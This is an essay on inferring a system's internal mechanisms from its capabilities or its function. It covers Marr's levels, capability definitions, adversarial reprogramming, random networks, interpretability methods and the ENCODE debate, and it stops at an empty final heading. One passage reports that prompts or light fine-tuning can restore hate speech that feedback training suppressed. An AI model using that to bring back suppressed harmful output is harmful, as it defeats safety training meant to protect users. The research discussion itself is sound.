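# Inferring a system's internal mechanisms from its designed function and from its capabilities

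## Mechanism, capability and function

The mechanism of a system is its parts, what each part does, and how the parts work together to produce a behaviour. Researchers often have to infer a mechanism because they cannot observe it directly. It is hard to look inside a living brain, and although the owner of a neural network can print out every number in it, there may be billions of numbers, all unlabelled. Some researchers start from the system's capabilities: they test what it can do, push it to its limits or disable pieces of it, and reason back to the parts. Others start from its function, the job that an engineer, a training process or natural selection shaped it to do, and work out what a system with that job ought to contain before they look. Biologists and psychologists used both approaches long before anyone tried them on neural networks.

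A supermarket cash register can add prices, hold a door open with its weight, and print a strip of nonsense when someone leans on the keys. These are all capabilities, but only adding prices is its function, and only that explains why it has number keys, why the total returns to zero for each new customer, and why something inside carries from the cents column to the next. The nonsense is still some evidence about the mechanism. It proves that there is a printer in the case and shows which characters the printer has, but it doesn't explain why most of them are digits.

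A capability is something a system would reliably succeed at under suitable conditions, whether or not it normally does it. Door-stopping is a capability of the register. A function, informally, is what a system or part is for, and the register is for adding. Philosophers disagree about whether a function depends on the maker's intention, a history of selection, or a part's present contribution to the whole. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) take a very similar definition of mechanism from the philosophy of science and add that mechanisms nest. A neuron's firing is one step in a larger mechanism and has its own mechanism, in which ion channels open and close. Anyone making a claim about "the" mechanism of something therefore needs to specify which behaviour it explains and in how much detail.

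### Marr's three levels

In his book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) used the cash register to argue that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels. The computational level covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the device represents its inputs and outputs, and the procedure that turns one into the other. The implementation level covers the hardware.

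The register computes addition, which maps a pair of numbers to a single number. Marr explains that it adds rather than multiplies because each of the rules shoppers already feel to be fair matches a property of addition.

| Property of addition | Example | Rule of fair payment |
|---|---|---|
| Zero changes nothing | 4 + 0 = 4 | Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with something costs the same as the something |
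| Order does not matter | 3 + 4 = 4 + 3 | The cashier can take the goods in any order and reach the same bill |
| Grouping does not matter | (3 + 4) + 5 = 3 + (4 + 5) | A shopper who splits the goods into two piles and pays for each pays the same overall |
| Every number has an inverse | 4 + (−4) = 0 | A shopper who buys an item and returns it for a refund has spent nothing |

Multiplication fails in the first row because 4 × 0 = 0, so a free item would reduce the bill to zero. The table contains no information about wheels or circuits, and someone could fill it in by studying shops without seeing a cash register.

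Taken strictly, these rules allow operations other than addition, although Marr calls it a mathematical theorem that they define addition. Suppose a register wrote prices in binary and put a 1 in the total wherever the digits of two prices differed and a 0 wherever they agreed. That operation obeys all four rules, yet it charges 6 cents for a 3-cent item and a 5-cent item together, and nothing for two identical items. Adding the rule that a one-cent item raises any bill by exactly one cent leaves only ordinary addition of whole cents. The missing rule is easy to spot here because everybody knows what the bill should come to. In less familiar cases an investigator may omit a constraint without noticing, and the conclusion about what the system computes will then seem better supported than it is.

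Someone who knows that the register adds still doesn't know the algorithmic level, which covers how it represents numbers and what procedure it uses to add them. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and each notation makes some facts easier to see than others. Powers of ten are easy to spot in decimal, and powers of two in binary. Adding is easy in either and hard in Roman numerals. A designer who chooses decimal digits can use the schoolbook procedure (start from the right, carry when a column exceeds 9) or other procedures, some of them faster and some more tolerant of small errors in the data. Marr notes that business computers and pocket calculators of his day mostly worked directly in decimal, whereas general-purpose computers converted everything to binary and back. A user who saw only correct sums could not have told which kind of machine produced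 them.

The same procedure can also run on different hardware. A child who adds in columns with a pencil may be following the same procedure that the wires in the register carry out. Marr also cites a tic-tac-toe program that cannot lose, which W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set.

He describes the three levels as "coupled, but only loosely". This coupling allows inference from one level to another. Brains can add wires easily, because the wires grow individually and in three dimensions, so brains suit parallel procedures. Conventional electronics confines wiring more or less to two dimensions and often does better with serial procedures. The task, at the top level, also narrows what the lower levels can be without fixing them. If prices arrive one at a time and the bill comes at the end, the register has to store either the running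 total or the list of prices in the meantime. We can predict that from the task alone, but not whether the register stores them with a brass wheel or a binary counter.

Marr's own research on vision illustrates this looseness. In 1976 he and Tomaso Poggio published an algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes. Experiments on what people perceive, and where their perception breaks down, convinced both men that the brain does not use this algorithm. In 1979 they published a second one that fitted such evidence much better, but they did not change their account of what the visual system has to compute.

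Marr's work on colour was less successful, because a sensible account of the task and a workable algorithm led him to a false claim about the retina. Edwin Land and John McCann had proposed that the eye must separate the reflectance of surfaces from the lighting, and could do so by filtering out gradual changes, since lighting usually varies gradually and surfaces often change sharply at their edges. Berthold Horn devised a parallel algorithm for this, and in 1974 Marr suggested how neurons in the retina might carry it out. By the time of *Vision*, he still admired the style of this analysis but no longer believed it was correct for colour vision or for the retina.

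Even so, Marr thought the computational level was the most important of the three, because the computations behind perception depend more on the problem than on the hardware that solves it. He compared studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight from feathers without aerodynamics. In *From Function to Structure*, Cosmides and Tooby (1995) later extended this reasoning to minds shaped by natural selection.

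### Predicting behaviour without opening the case

Marr's levels classify explanations, whereas *Intentional Systems*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), classifies predictions, using a chess computer as its example. From the physical stance, one predicts what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, one assumes that the machine has a certain design and that each functional part does its job. From the intentional stance, one treats the machine as a rational agent with goals and information, and expects it to make the best move. Dennett assigns the physical stance to the person who repairs the computer, the design stance to the person who redesigns it, and the intentional stance to its opponent. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) uses an alarm clock that shows the strength and the limit of the design stance. Almost anyone can predict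 when the clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what it will do when filled with liquid helium requires physics. Because the clock would ring on time with either mechanism, a correct prediction is no evidence about which one it has. To learn about the gears, one needs a more detailed description of the design, from which different predictions follow.

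### What training does to a neural network

The problem is harder with a neural network, because no engineer works out its detailed design. A network performs a large amount of simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output to other units. After training, the weights stay the same for every input. The activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes for a particular input.

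Training sets the weights. Engineers choose a loss, a single number that is high when the output is bad and low when it is good. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight *w*, how the loss *L* would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* sets the step size. The computer repeats this update over enormous numbers of examples. Engineers write the loss, the update rule and the architecture (which units feed which), but nobody writes the procedure that the finished weights carry out.

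Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common scheme that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and successive layers adjust that list based on the surrounding text, so "bat" may lose its animal associations if "baseball" came earlier. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

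Next-token prediction is only part of what shapes a current model, because developers then train it further. They show it examples of instructions being followed well, collect human ratings of its answers, and adjust its weights to make the answers people prefer more likely. For mathematics and programming, they can also reward results that a computer can check, such as a correct final number or code that passes its tests. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability increasingly come from refinement after the main training.

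It is not obvious how Marr's levels apply to a neural network. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) puts the training objective at the computational level and the weights and units at the implementation level. Keller and Eisenmann treat the computer's logic gates as the physical substrate and the model's matrix multiplications as a well-defined algorithm, which would mean that the two lower levels are already known. In one sense they are, but two networks with the same architecture perform the same sequence of multiplications even if one translates French and the other plays chess. A claim about a network's mechanism has to describe the procedure that its particular weights carry out, and that procedure is still unknown.

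Ku and colleagues reasonably recommend starting from the training objective, which people wrote down and which is therefore one of the few well-understood things about these systems. But Keller and Eisenmann note that language models show abilities that researchers have failed to predict from the objective, data and architecture together. Although next-token prediction is precisely defined, it does little to narrow down what a model will learn, since almost anything people write about can help determine the next word. Success at a task also does not show which algorithm a model uses because, as Williams and colleagues point out, researchers in the field generally accept that many different algorithms can do any given task.

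### Looking and intervening

Researchers can test claims about a neural network's mechanisms because they can record and alter every activation. A probe is a simple model trained to read a chosen quantity from the network's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Ablation, which biologists call lesioning, means disabling a part, often by setting its activations to zero, and seeing what fails. In activation patching, researchers save an internal state while the network processes one input and insert it while the network processes another. In a cash register, this would be like copying the running total from one customer's purchase into the middle of the next customer's. If the final bill changes by exactly the difference between the two running totals, the altered component holds the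 total and later steps depend on it.

Some interventions don't require access to a system's internals. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) treats changing the prompt, the text a user gives a model, as a causal intervention too, at a different level of the system. A capability-first study may use any of these methods to elicit or disrupt what a system can do, then infer its parts from the results. A function-first study derives a hypothesis about the parts from the system's task, then uses the same methods to test it. For a cash register, either route should lead to the running total. For a language model, an impressive performance may come from any of several procedures, and the stated objective may leave most of the internals undetermined. Which starting point supports a conclusion about mechanism, and under which conditions?

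## What a capability is, and what it shows about the inside

Inferring a system's mechanisms from its capabilities requires knowing which capabilities it has, and a test score alone does not settle that. A system can pass by luck or by a shortcut, and it can fail because the tester asked badly. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose a definition meant to handle both problems, on which a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried".

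### Succeeding when it "tries"

Their running example is a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He could judge one vase correctly by guessing, or judge badly in a dim room despite having the skill. He might even sort a whole test collection correctly without the skill, because he memorised those vases earlier or because he is sorting by damage and only the forgeries happen to be damaged.

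Language models can pass tests in the same ways. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Harding and Sharadin recount that much of that score came from shortcuts, such as answering yes whenever the two sentences shared enough words, and that BERT did worse when the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. They also cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions.

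On their full definition, a model has the capability to do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across questions whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method of picking words from the model's probabilities. "Trying" to do X is shorthand for producing output that is best explained this way, and it doesn't imply that the model has a will.

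Suppose someone asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. To check whether it was trying to add, a tester can change something that matters to addition, such as replacing 23 with 24, and the answer should change. The tester can also change something that doesn't matter, such as rewording "what is 23 + 34?" as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?", and the answer should stay the same. If the user had first told the model to output 57 whatever the question, it would still answer 57 after 23 became 24. If the user had asked for a random number between 50 and 60 and happened to get 57, a harmless rewording would probably produce a different number. In neither case was the model trying to add, even though 57 is the correct sum. A model that always answers one too high would pass both checks, even though its sums are wrong.

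An evaluator following this method tests the model under several sets of conditions, each time discarding the outputs that were not attempts and counting successes among the rest. If the model succeeds reliably under any one set of conditions, it has the capability. If only a few attempts remain, the evaluator should be cautious.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that this behavioural test cannot separate two capabilities that would produce the same outputs in every condition. They also note that for some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, which leaves almost no harmless changes to test. In such cases, they suggest, finding the best explanation may require looking inside the model. This complicates a capability-first study, because researchers who hope to learn about the mechanism from the capability may first need to know something about the mechanism to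 be sure of the capability.

The phrase "some set of background conditions" also allows a prompt to contain a great deal of help. At the extreme, the evaluator could do the sum and ask the model to repeat the result. Harding and Sharadin can exclude that case because the model is repeating rather than adding. But their definition doesn't limit how much help an evaluator may give short of dictating the answer.

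### Capability, propensity and function

A propensity is what a system tends to do in ordinary use. In chatbots, it can differ greatly from capability. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, a chatbot produces hate speech far less often. Harding and Sharadin argue that the model usually keeps the ability and only tries less often, since carefully chosen prompts or a little further training can bring the behaviour back. They recommend separately reporting how often a model tries to do something and whether it succeeds when it tries. Whether reinforcement learning can also add capabilities is disputed.

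They also consider a model trained so well that no prompt could make it attempt hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. One fix, which they borrow from the philosophy of human abilities, is to require that some action leading to success be practically available to the system. For a language model, they measure availability by how likely the model is to produce the text that would count as that action.

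Function is separate from both capability and propensity. If a shopkeeper used a cash register only as a doorstop, holding the door would be the register's strongest propensity, but its function would still be adding.

When a model doesn't currently display a capability, Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call the capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. Steering means adding a chosen list of numbers to a model's activations as it runs. In one experiment, they took two versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, one with and one without the training that follows pretraining. They ran both on the same unlabelled questions and recorded the typical difference in activations at each layer. They then fitted a linear map from the small model's activations to those of a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, used the map to translate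 the difference, and added the result to the larger model's activations as it ran. The larger model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, while the 14B model that had received the further training scored 67.8%.

The added numbers were the same for every question, so they could not have contained the answers. Most of what the model needed to solve the extra problems must already have been in its weights. It is less clear what changed. Balasubramanian and colleagues use "capability" and "behaviour" interchangeably, and an accuracy score does not show whether the steered model attempted careful reasoning more often or reasoned better when it did. Calling a capability "absent" is also risky, because researchers may later find a better way to elicit it, as happened with image classifiers.

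### How long the list of capabilities gets

In 2018 the standard test of computer vision was ImageNet, a collection of photographs that networks had to sort into 1,000 categories such as "ostrich" and "white shark". In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) made six networks trained on ImageNet do other jobs without changing their weights. They placed a small picture in the middle of a large frame of coloured noise and gave the whole image to the network. One job was to count the white squares in the small picture, which had between one and ten. They arbitrarily matched the first ten ImageNet categories, in order, to the numbers one to ten, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten.

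Gradient descent produced the frame by adjusting its pixels instead of the network's weights. The same frame was then used with every small picture. With a suitable frame, the six networks counted squares with 97.6% to 99.99% accuracy. Other frames made them read handwritten digits (95.0% to 97.5% on digits not used in the search) and sort small photographs into ten new categories (58.6% to 69.1%).

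To test whether the networks succeeded because digits resemble photographs, Elsayed and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every digit in the same way, which destroyed any visible shape. The networks still scored about 97%. But when they repeated the ordinary digit task on the same six designs with random weights, five scored between 10% and 45%, where guessing would give about 10%, and one scored 93%. They concluded that the original training was important, though they allowed that the random weights might have been badly scaled.

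Badly scaled weights were a large part of why earlier attempts to reprogram random networks failed. In *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, Englert and Lazić (2022) reran the digit experiment on six untrained network designs, carefully choosing the starting values of the layers that rescale activations. For some ways of combining the digit with the frame, all six scored not far below the trained networks of 2018. Random networks can therefore have the capability, even though the earlier experiments failed to show it.

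Englert and Lazić also proved that a random network can be reprogrammed for a new task by adding one fixed pattern to every input. Their network has one hidden layer, whose units output zero whenever their summed input is negative, and the new task is to sort inputs into two groups. By chance, some units push the output towards the right answer and others push it towards the wrong one. If the network has no more hidden units than input numbers, the pattern can drive the summed inputs of the unhelpful units far enough below zero to silence them, while leaving the helpful units unchanged. Under some further conditions, accuracy can be made arbitrarily close to 100%. No part of such a network is there to do the new task, and the pattern only selects parts that happen to be useful. Englert and Lazić also proved that training can remove this flexibility. Certain networks trained on certain cleanly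 separated data do no better than chance on new tasks of this kind, whatever pattern is added.

Language models have a similar history. They are usually transformers, networks that use an operation called attention to let each position in a text draw on information from other positions. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) gave small two-layer transformers random weights, froze the layers between input and output, and trained only the embeddings. The input embeddings are lists of numbers that stand for each token and position, and the output embeddings are lists of numbers that turn the final activations into a choice of token. They tried four tasks: modular addition, look-up, adding ten-digit numbers, and judging whether brackets balance. Modular addition wraps round like a clock, here at 199. In the look-up task, the model sees pairs of markers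 and values, then one of the markers again, and has to give its value. The width in the table is the number of activations the model keeps for each position.

| Task | Random, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Look-up | 100% | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
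| Balanced brackets | 100% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 100% |

It is unlikely that the trained embeddings solved the bracket task with little help from the random layers. The task has only four tokens, and the wide model still scored 100% when Zhong and Andreas left the position embeddings random too, so training had adjusted only about 8,000 numbers. They also measured how much arbitrary information embeddings can hold by training models to memorise a random table. A fully trained model learned about 80% of it, and the model with random layers learned under 5%. They suggest that a wide random network contains many different computations, each confined to its own small subspace of the activations, and that the embeddings steer the input into a subspace where the right computation happens. This also explains the poor results at width 16, where there are few such subspaces to choose from.

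In modular addition, the learned embeddings arranged the numbers in circles, as they do in fully trained models. In the look-up task, the attention patterns resembled ones that researchers had described in trained models.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, went further and left even the embeddings random. They used a soft prompt, a series of number lists placed in front of the input where tokens would normally go. They proved that for almost every random setting of a one-layer attention network, some soft prompt makes it approximate any function from a very broad class (roughly, those on a bounded domain whose output does not jump). The prompt makes attention imitate a classical formula:

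*f̂*(*x*) = Σ *wᵢ* *yᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = exp(−‖*x* − *xᵢ*‖² / 2*h*²)

Each *xᵢ* is an example input, *yᵢ* is the right answer for it, and *h* sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. The network answers a new question *x* by averaging the examples' answers, giving most weight to the nearest examples. Each entry in the prompt holds one example, and a longer prompt gives a closer approximation. The network does the weighted averaging, and everything specific to the task comes from the prompt.

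*Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026), an engineering survey, treats soft prompts, which are learned inputs, as an established way to adapt a model without changing its weights, with many variants. This means that people now routinely draw new capabilities from fixed networks by optimising the input.

A complete list of a network's capabilities would therefore have no natural end. For an ImageNet classifier, it would include counting squares by outputting shark labels, and for Hsu and Lai's random network, it would include every function in their class. Most of these capabilities don't explain why the network has the parts it has. Someone who searched the ImageNet classifier for a counting module because it can count squares would be looking for something that nobody built and that training never rewarded.

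How much an elicited capability reveals depends on how much the eliciting input supplied. The frame for counting squares had roughly 264,000 adjustable numbers, so it could supply far more than a typed question. Harding and Sharadin suggest something similar about fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. If very little fine-tuning is enough to produce a capability, they take that as indirect evidence that the original model already had it. They suggest measuring how hard a capability is to elicit by the amount of computation required.

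### Breaking a microprocessor one transistor at a time

One can also remove parts of a system, rather than add to its input, and see which capabilities disappear. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried this and other standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a processor whose workings engineers already know completely. It was used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced every connection between its 3,510 transistors, the switches it computes with, which made it possible to simulate the voltage on every wire.

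Jonas and Kording treated the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as the chip's behaviours. They disabled the transistors one at a time in the simulation and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two of the games. A researcher who found a brain cell whose removal stopped only one behaviour might wrongly conclude that the cell was dedicated to that behaviour.

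None of the chip's transistors is specific to *Donkey Kong*. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for instance by adding two stored numbers. Each transistor is part of a small general-purpose circuit, such as one that adds two binary digits and passes on the carry. *Donkey Kong* presumably needs one of these circuits while starting up and the other two games don't. Similarly, if the part of a cash register that carries from cents to dollars broke, the register would get the total wrong for a trolley of groceries but right for a single newspaper, even though that part isn't specific to groceries.

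The 1,565 transistors that seemed not to matter are also easy to misread, because a lesion result always depends on which behaviours the experimenter chose to check. The simulation was too slow to play the games for any useful length of time, so the test covered only starting up, and a circuit that none of the three start-up routines used would have seemed not to matter.

Other methods gave equally tempting results. Some transistors switched more often at particular brightness levels of the last pixel drawn, just as some cells in the visual system respond to particular features of an image. But the five that Jonas and Kording displayed had no direct role in setting brightness. A statistical method for detecting influence between regions correctly found that the registers, where the chip stores numbers, affect the accumulator, where it collects results. In *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's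 influence on the registers, which certainly exists. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. Those signals are real and important, but finding them does not explain how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording are careful about comparing the chip with brains, which are noisier, far larger and better able to compensate for damage. They also say that the lesions would have been easier to interpret if they had made the chip perform the same mathematical operation at every step, and that someone who understood binary numbers might have succeeded by searching specifically for an adder. Both suggestions start from what the chip is for. Knowing that the chip does arithmetic on binary numbers would have prompted someone to look for an adder, but a list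 of which games fail would not.

The effects of disabling a part are harder to interpret in a living brain than in the chip. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region stopped a bird's song at once, whereas permanently destroying it caused only a temporary loss. The sudden silencing had disrupted circuits downstream. In neural networks too, when researchers disable some attention components, later ones partly make up for the loss. An ablation therefore shows the combined effect of losing a part and of how the remaining parts react.

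### What a network contains and what it normally uses

Methods that read or change activations directly have the same difficulty. They can show that a network holds some information, or that a certain change would alter its output, without showing what happens when the network runs undisturbed.

Suppose a probe learns to predict each word's part of speech from a language model's activations. The activations might only identify the word, and the probe itself might have learned which words are nouns and which are verbs. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this with a control task. They gave every word an arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always be type 7 and "run" always type 12, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The language model cannot have learned labels the researchers had just made up, so a probe that predicts them well must be memorising words. Hewitt and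 Liang called the gap between a probe's scores on the real and control tasks its selectivity. Probes with a hidden layer often scored well on both tasks, so their success on the real task was weak evidence that the model itself distinguished parts of speech.

A selective probe shows only that the information can be read from the network's activations. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network uses the information, with a method they called amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the direction it relied on from the activations, and repeated this until no linear probe could find the property. Then they checked whether the network had become worse at predicting words. Deleting any direction does some damage, so they compared the result with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. Hu and colleagues summarise the evidence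 as showing that how well a probe can read a property is not a reliable guide to how much the network's behaviour depends on it. Likewise, many areas of the human visual system carry information about what kind of object a person is seeing, but only some of that information predicts how the person will categorise it.

Another popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers look at the text that activates each item and give it a name, such as "legal terms". Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found that automated scoring rated the items about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. This can happen because text itself has structure, and even a random network preserves some of it. If the word "court"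 reliably produces a particular pattern of activations, a dictionary can contain an item for "court" although the model has learned nothing about courts. Being easy to name is therefore poor evidence that training put a feature there, though features in trained models may still be meaningful. Researchers should make the same measurements on a random network for comparison.

Activation patching, which inserts an activation from one run into another, seems safer, since it tests whether a state affects the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued that it can mislead too when researchers patch one direction within a group of activations. A tiny network is enough to show the problem. It takes a number *x* and has three hidden units:

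*a* = *x*, *b* = 0, *c* = *x*, and output = 2*b* + *c*

The output always equals *x*, and it comes entirely from *c*. The output doesn't depend on *a*. It would respond to *b*, but *b* is always zero, so this pathway is dormant. An investigator could run the network on 3 and patch in the value from a run on 5 along the direction in which *a* and *b* rise equally. The sum *a* + *b* then has to go from 3 to 5, and the patch divides the increase equally, giving *a* = 4 and *b* = 1. The output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The patch has copied information from *a*, which doesn't affect the output, into a pathway that the network never uses, but the result is the same as if the network stored *x* along that direction for later use. Patching *a* or *b* alone changes nothing, which gives the investigator a clue that something is wrong.

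Makelov and colleagues reported that this happens in GPT-2, a real language model. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since it would also rule out explanations that most people would consider good, and that the real examples arose from the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. The dispute is partly about what a successful patch is supposed to prove. In the toy network, changing the combined direction does control the output, so the patch is good evidence about what someone could make the network do. It misleads only when someone takes it to describe how the network produces its answer without intervention. The same caution applies to interchange interventions, which also swap internal states between inputs.

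Hu and colleagues draw a related distinction between showing that a component makes a difference and showing what it does. They recommend stating the operation a component supposedly performs and predicting, before intervening, which later quantities should change and which should not.

### What a capability does establish

Despite these problems, when a fixed network reliably does something in response to an input, we can conclude that the network and the input together are sufficient for it. The frames of Elsayed and colleagues prove that an ImageNet classifier's weights can support square-counting, however strange the frames look. Existence proofs of this kind have settled arguments, such as whether a transformer must learn its internal weights before it can add ten-digit numbers. Zhong and Andreas produced one that could add them without learning those weights.

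The best performance anyone has obtained from a system is also a lower bound on what it can do, and later work can only raise that bound. Failures don't set an upper bound unless someone has a proof that covers every possible input, like the one Englert and Lazić supplied for certain trained networks. For the same reason, Harding and Sharadin think a fair comparison between two models should use the prompts that suit each one best, even if they differ, provided both models are attempting the task.

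Some capabilities are direct evidence about a system's internal mechanisms, because certain mechanisms cannot produce them. A linear model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, so, as Elsayed and colleagues point out, adding a frame around a small picture only adds a constant to the output. The frame can make the model favour one answer, but it cannot change how the model processes the picture. If one frame makes a classifier count squares and another makes it read digits by processing the picture differently, the classifier must contain nonlinear steps in which frame and picture interact.

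Balanced brackets allow a more exact argument. Suppose a device reads brackets one at a time from left to right, cannot look back, and always judges correctly whether a sequence of up to 60 brackets is balanced. After three opening brackets it must accept exactly three closing ones, and after four it must accept exactly four, so it cannot be in the same internal state in both cases. Between 0 and 30 brackets can be open at once in a sequence that ends up balanced, so the device needs at least 31 distinguishable states. A test containing only shallowly nested brackets would establish a smaller minimum. The argument depends on the device being unable to look back, so it does not carry over directly to a transformer, which can consult the whole sequence. It also does not identify the mechanism, since a device could pass by keeping a running count of unclosed brackets or by storing each one and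 crossing one off whenever a closing bracket arrives.

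## What it means for a system to have a function

A capability can rule out some mechanisms, but it does not explain why a system has the parts it has, as a function should. A human heart pumps blood, makes a thumping noise and adds about 300 grams to body weight. It does all three reliably, yet nearly everyone would call pumping its function and the other two side effects. Philosophers distinguish functions from side effects in different ways, and each way supports different inferences about a mechanism.

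### Three theories of function

An intended function is what a designer wanted a thing to do. Cash registers have one, but hearts don't unless somebody designed them. Intentions are poor evidence about a mechanism when the designer fails. For example, the intended function of a flywheel in a perpetual-motion machine might be to supply free energy, but no flywheel has ever done that.

The philosopher Robert Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, defined a part's function, in the causal-role sense, as what it contributes to some capacity of the whole. If the capacity is delivering oxygen to the muscles, the explanation includes the heart's pumping and leaves out the thumping. But an explanation of how a doctor can detect a leaky valve with a stethoscope has to include the thumping, which then has a causal-role function too. On this definition, a part's function depends on which capacity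 the investigator wants to explain and not on the part's history.

A selected function is the past effect that explains why a part is there. In *Functions*, Larry Wright (1973) proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X being there. Christopher Boorse replied with the case of a scientist whose hose leaks chlorine. The leak persists because the gas it releases knocks the scientist out before he can mend the hose, but nobody would call releasing gas the leak's function. Ruth Millikan (1984) and Karen Neander (1991) excluded such cases by requiring a history of selection. On their view, the heart's function is to pump, because animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, and the thumping sound is a by-product.

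*A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2016) gives three reasons for preferring selected effects theories. First, they distinguish functions from lucky accidents, so a nose is for breathing and not for holding up glasses. Second, they allow a part's function to explain why the part exists. Some biologists think, for example, that zebras have stripes because stripes deterred biting flies in the past. Third, they make sense of malfunction. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping because its history hasn't changed, whereas on a strict reading of Cummins it no longer contributes anything, so it has no function and can't malfunction.

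Garson accepts that biologists use "function" in more than one sense, sometimes to mean only what a structure does now. People get confused when they switch between senses without noticing, as happened with the human genome.

### How much of the human genome is functional?

In 2012 ENCODE, a consortium of several hundred scientists mapping the active parts of human DNA, reported that it could assign biochemical functions to 80.4% of the genome. Only one or two per cent of the genome codes for proteins, so this seemed to overturn the idea that most of it is junk. ENCODE counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it coded for a product, such as a protein or an RNA molecule, or if it showed a reproducible biochemical signature, such as a protein binding to it, in at least one type of cell.

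Biochemical events such as a protein binding to DNA can easily happen by chance. Many proteins that regulate genes recognise short DNA sequences. A particular sequence of six letters should occur at random about once every 4⁶ = 4,096 letters, or more than 700,000 times in a genome of three billion. A protein that binds at some of those places may be doing nothing useful there.

Dan Graur and colleagues (2013) and W. Ford Doolittle (2013) objected that ENCODE had treated biochemical activity as selected function. Carriers of a harmful mutation leave fewer descendants, so functional sequences change more slowly than other sequences. Graur and colleagues concluded from comparisons between species that less than 10% of the genome is functional. If the true figure were 80%, they argued, about 70% of the genome would be functional yet immune to harmful mutations. Doolittle asked what a similar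 survey would find in other animals. Some lungfish have genomes several hundred times as large as a pufferfish's. If biochemical activity rose in proportion to genome size, the more plausible explanation would be that most of it is useless, not that a lungfish needs hundreds of times as many functional sequences.

Estimates based on selection can be too low, because comparing species can miss sequences that became useful only recently or whose function doesn't depend on their exact letters. Rands and colleagues (2014) allowed for sequences that gain or lose importance over time and estimated 8.2%. In the same year Kellis and colleagues, many of them members of ENCODE, published a clarification that distinguished biochemical, evolutionary and genetic evidence. They accepted that biochemical activity alone doesn't prove that a sequence matters to the organism, and considered ENCODE's map far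 more important than any provisional estimate of the functional share. They also noted that corrections to the species comparisons raised the estimate to around 12–15%.

The 80% and the 8% are therefore answers to different questions. A biologist can use ENCODE's evidence to predict that a certain protein will bind at a certain place in a certain kind of cell. The binding could be a causal-role function, but only if it also helps to explain some capacity of the cell. A biologist can use evidence of selection to infer that damaging the sequence would probably have harmed the organism's ancestors. That evidence doesn't identify what the sequence does, so a biologist may be confident that a part has a selected function without knowing what the function is.

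Sean Eddy (2013) proposed inserting a few million letters of random DNA into a human cell and running ENCODE's tests on them. The amount of activity detected would show how much to expect from DNA with no history of selection. This is the same kind of control as running a sparse autoencoder on a transformer with random weights.

### A duplicate assembled by chance

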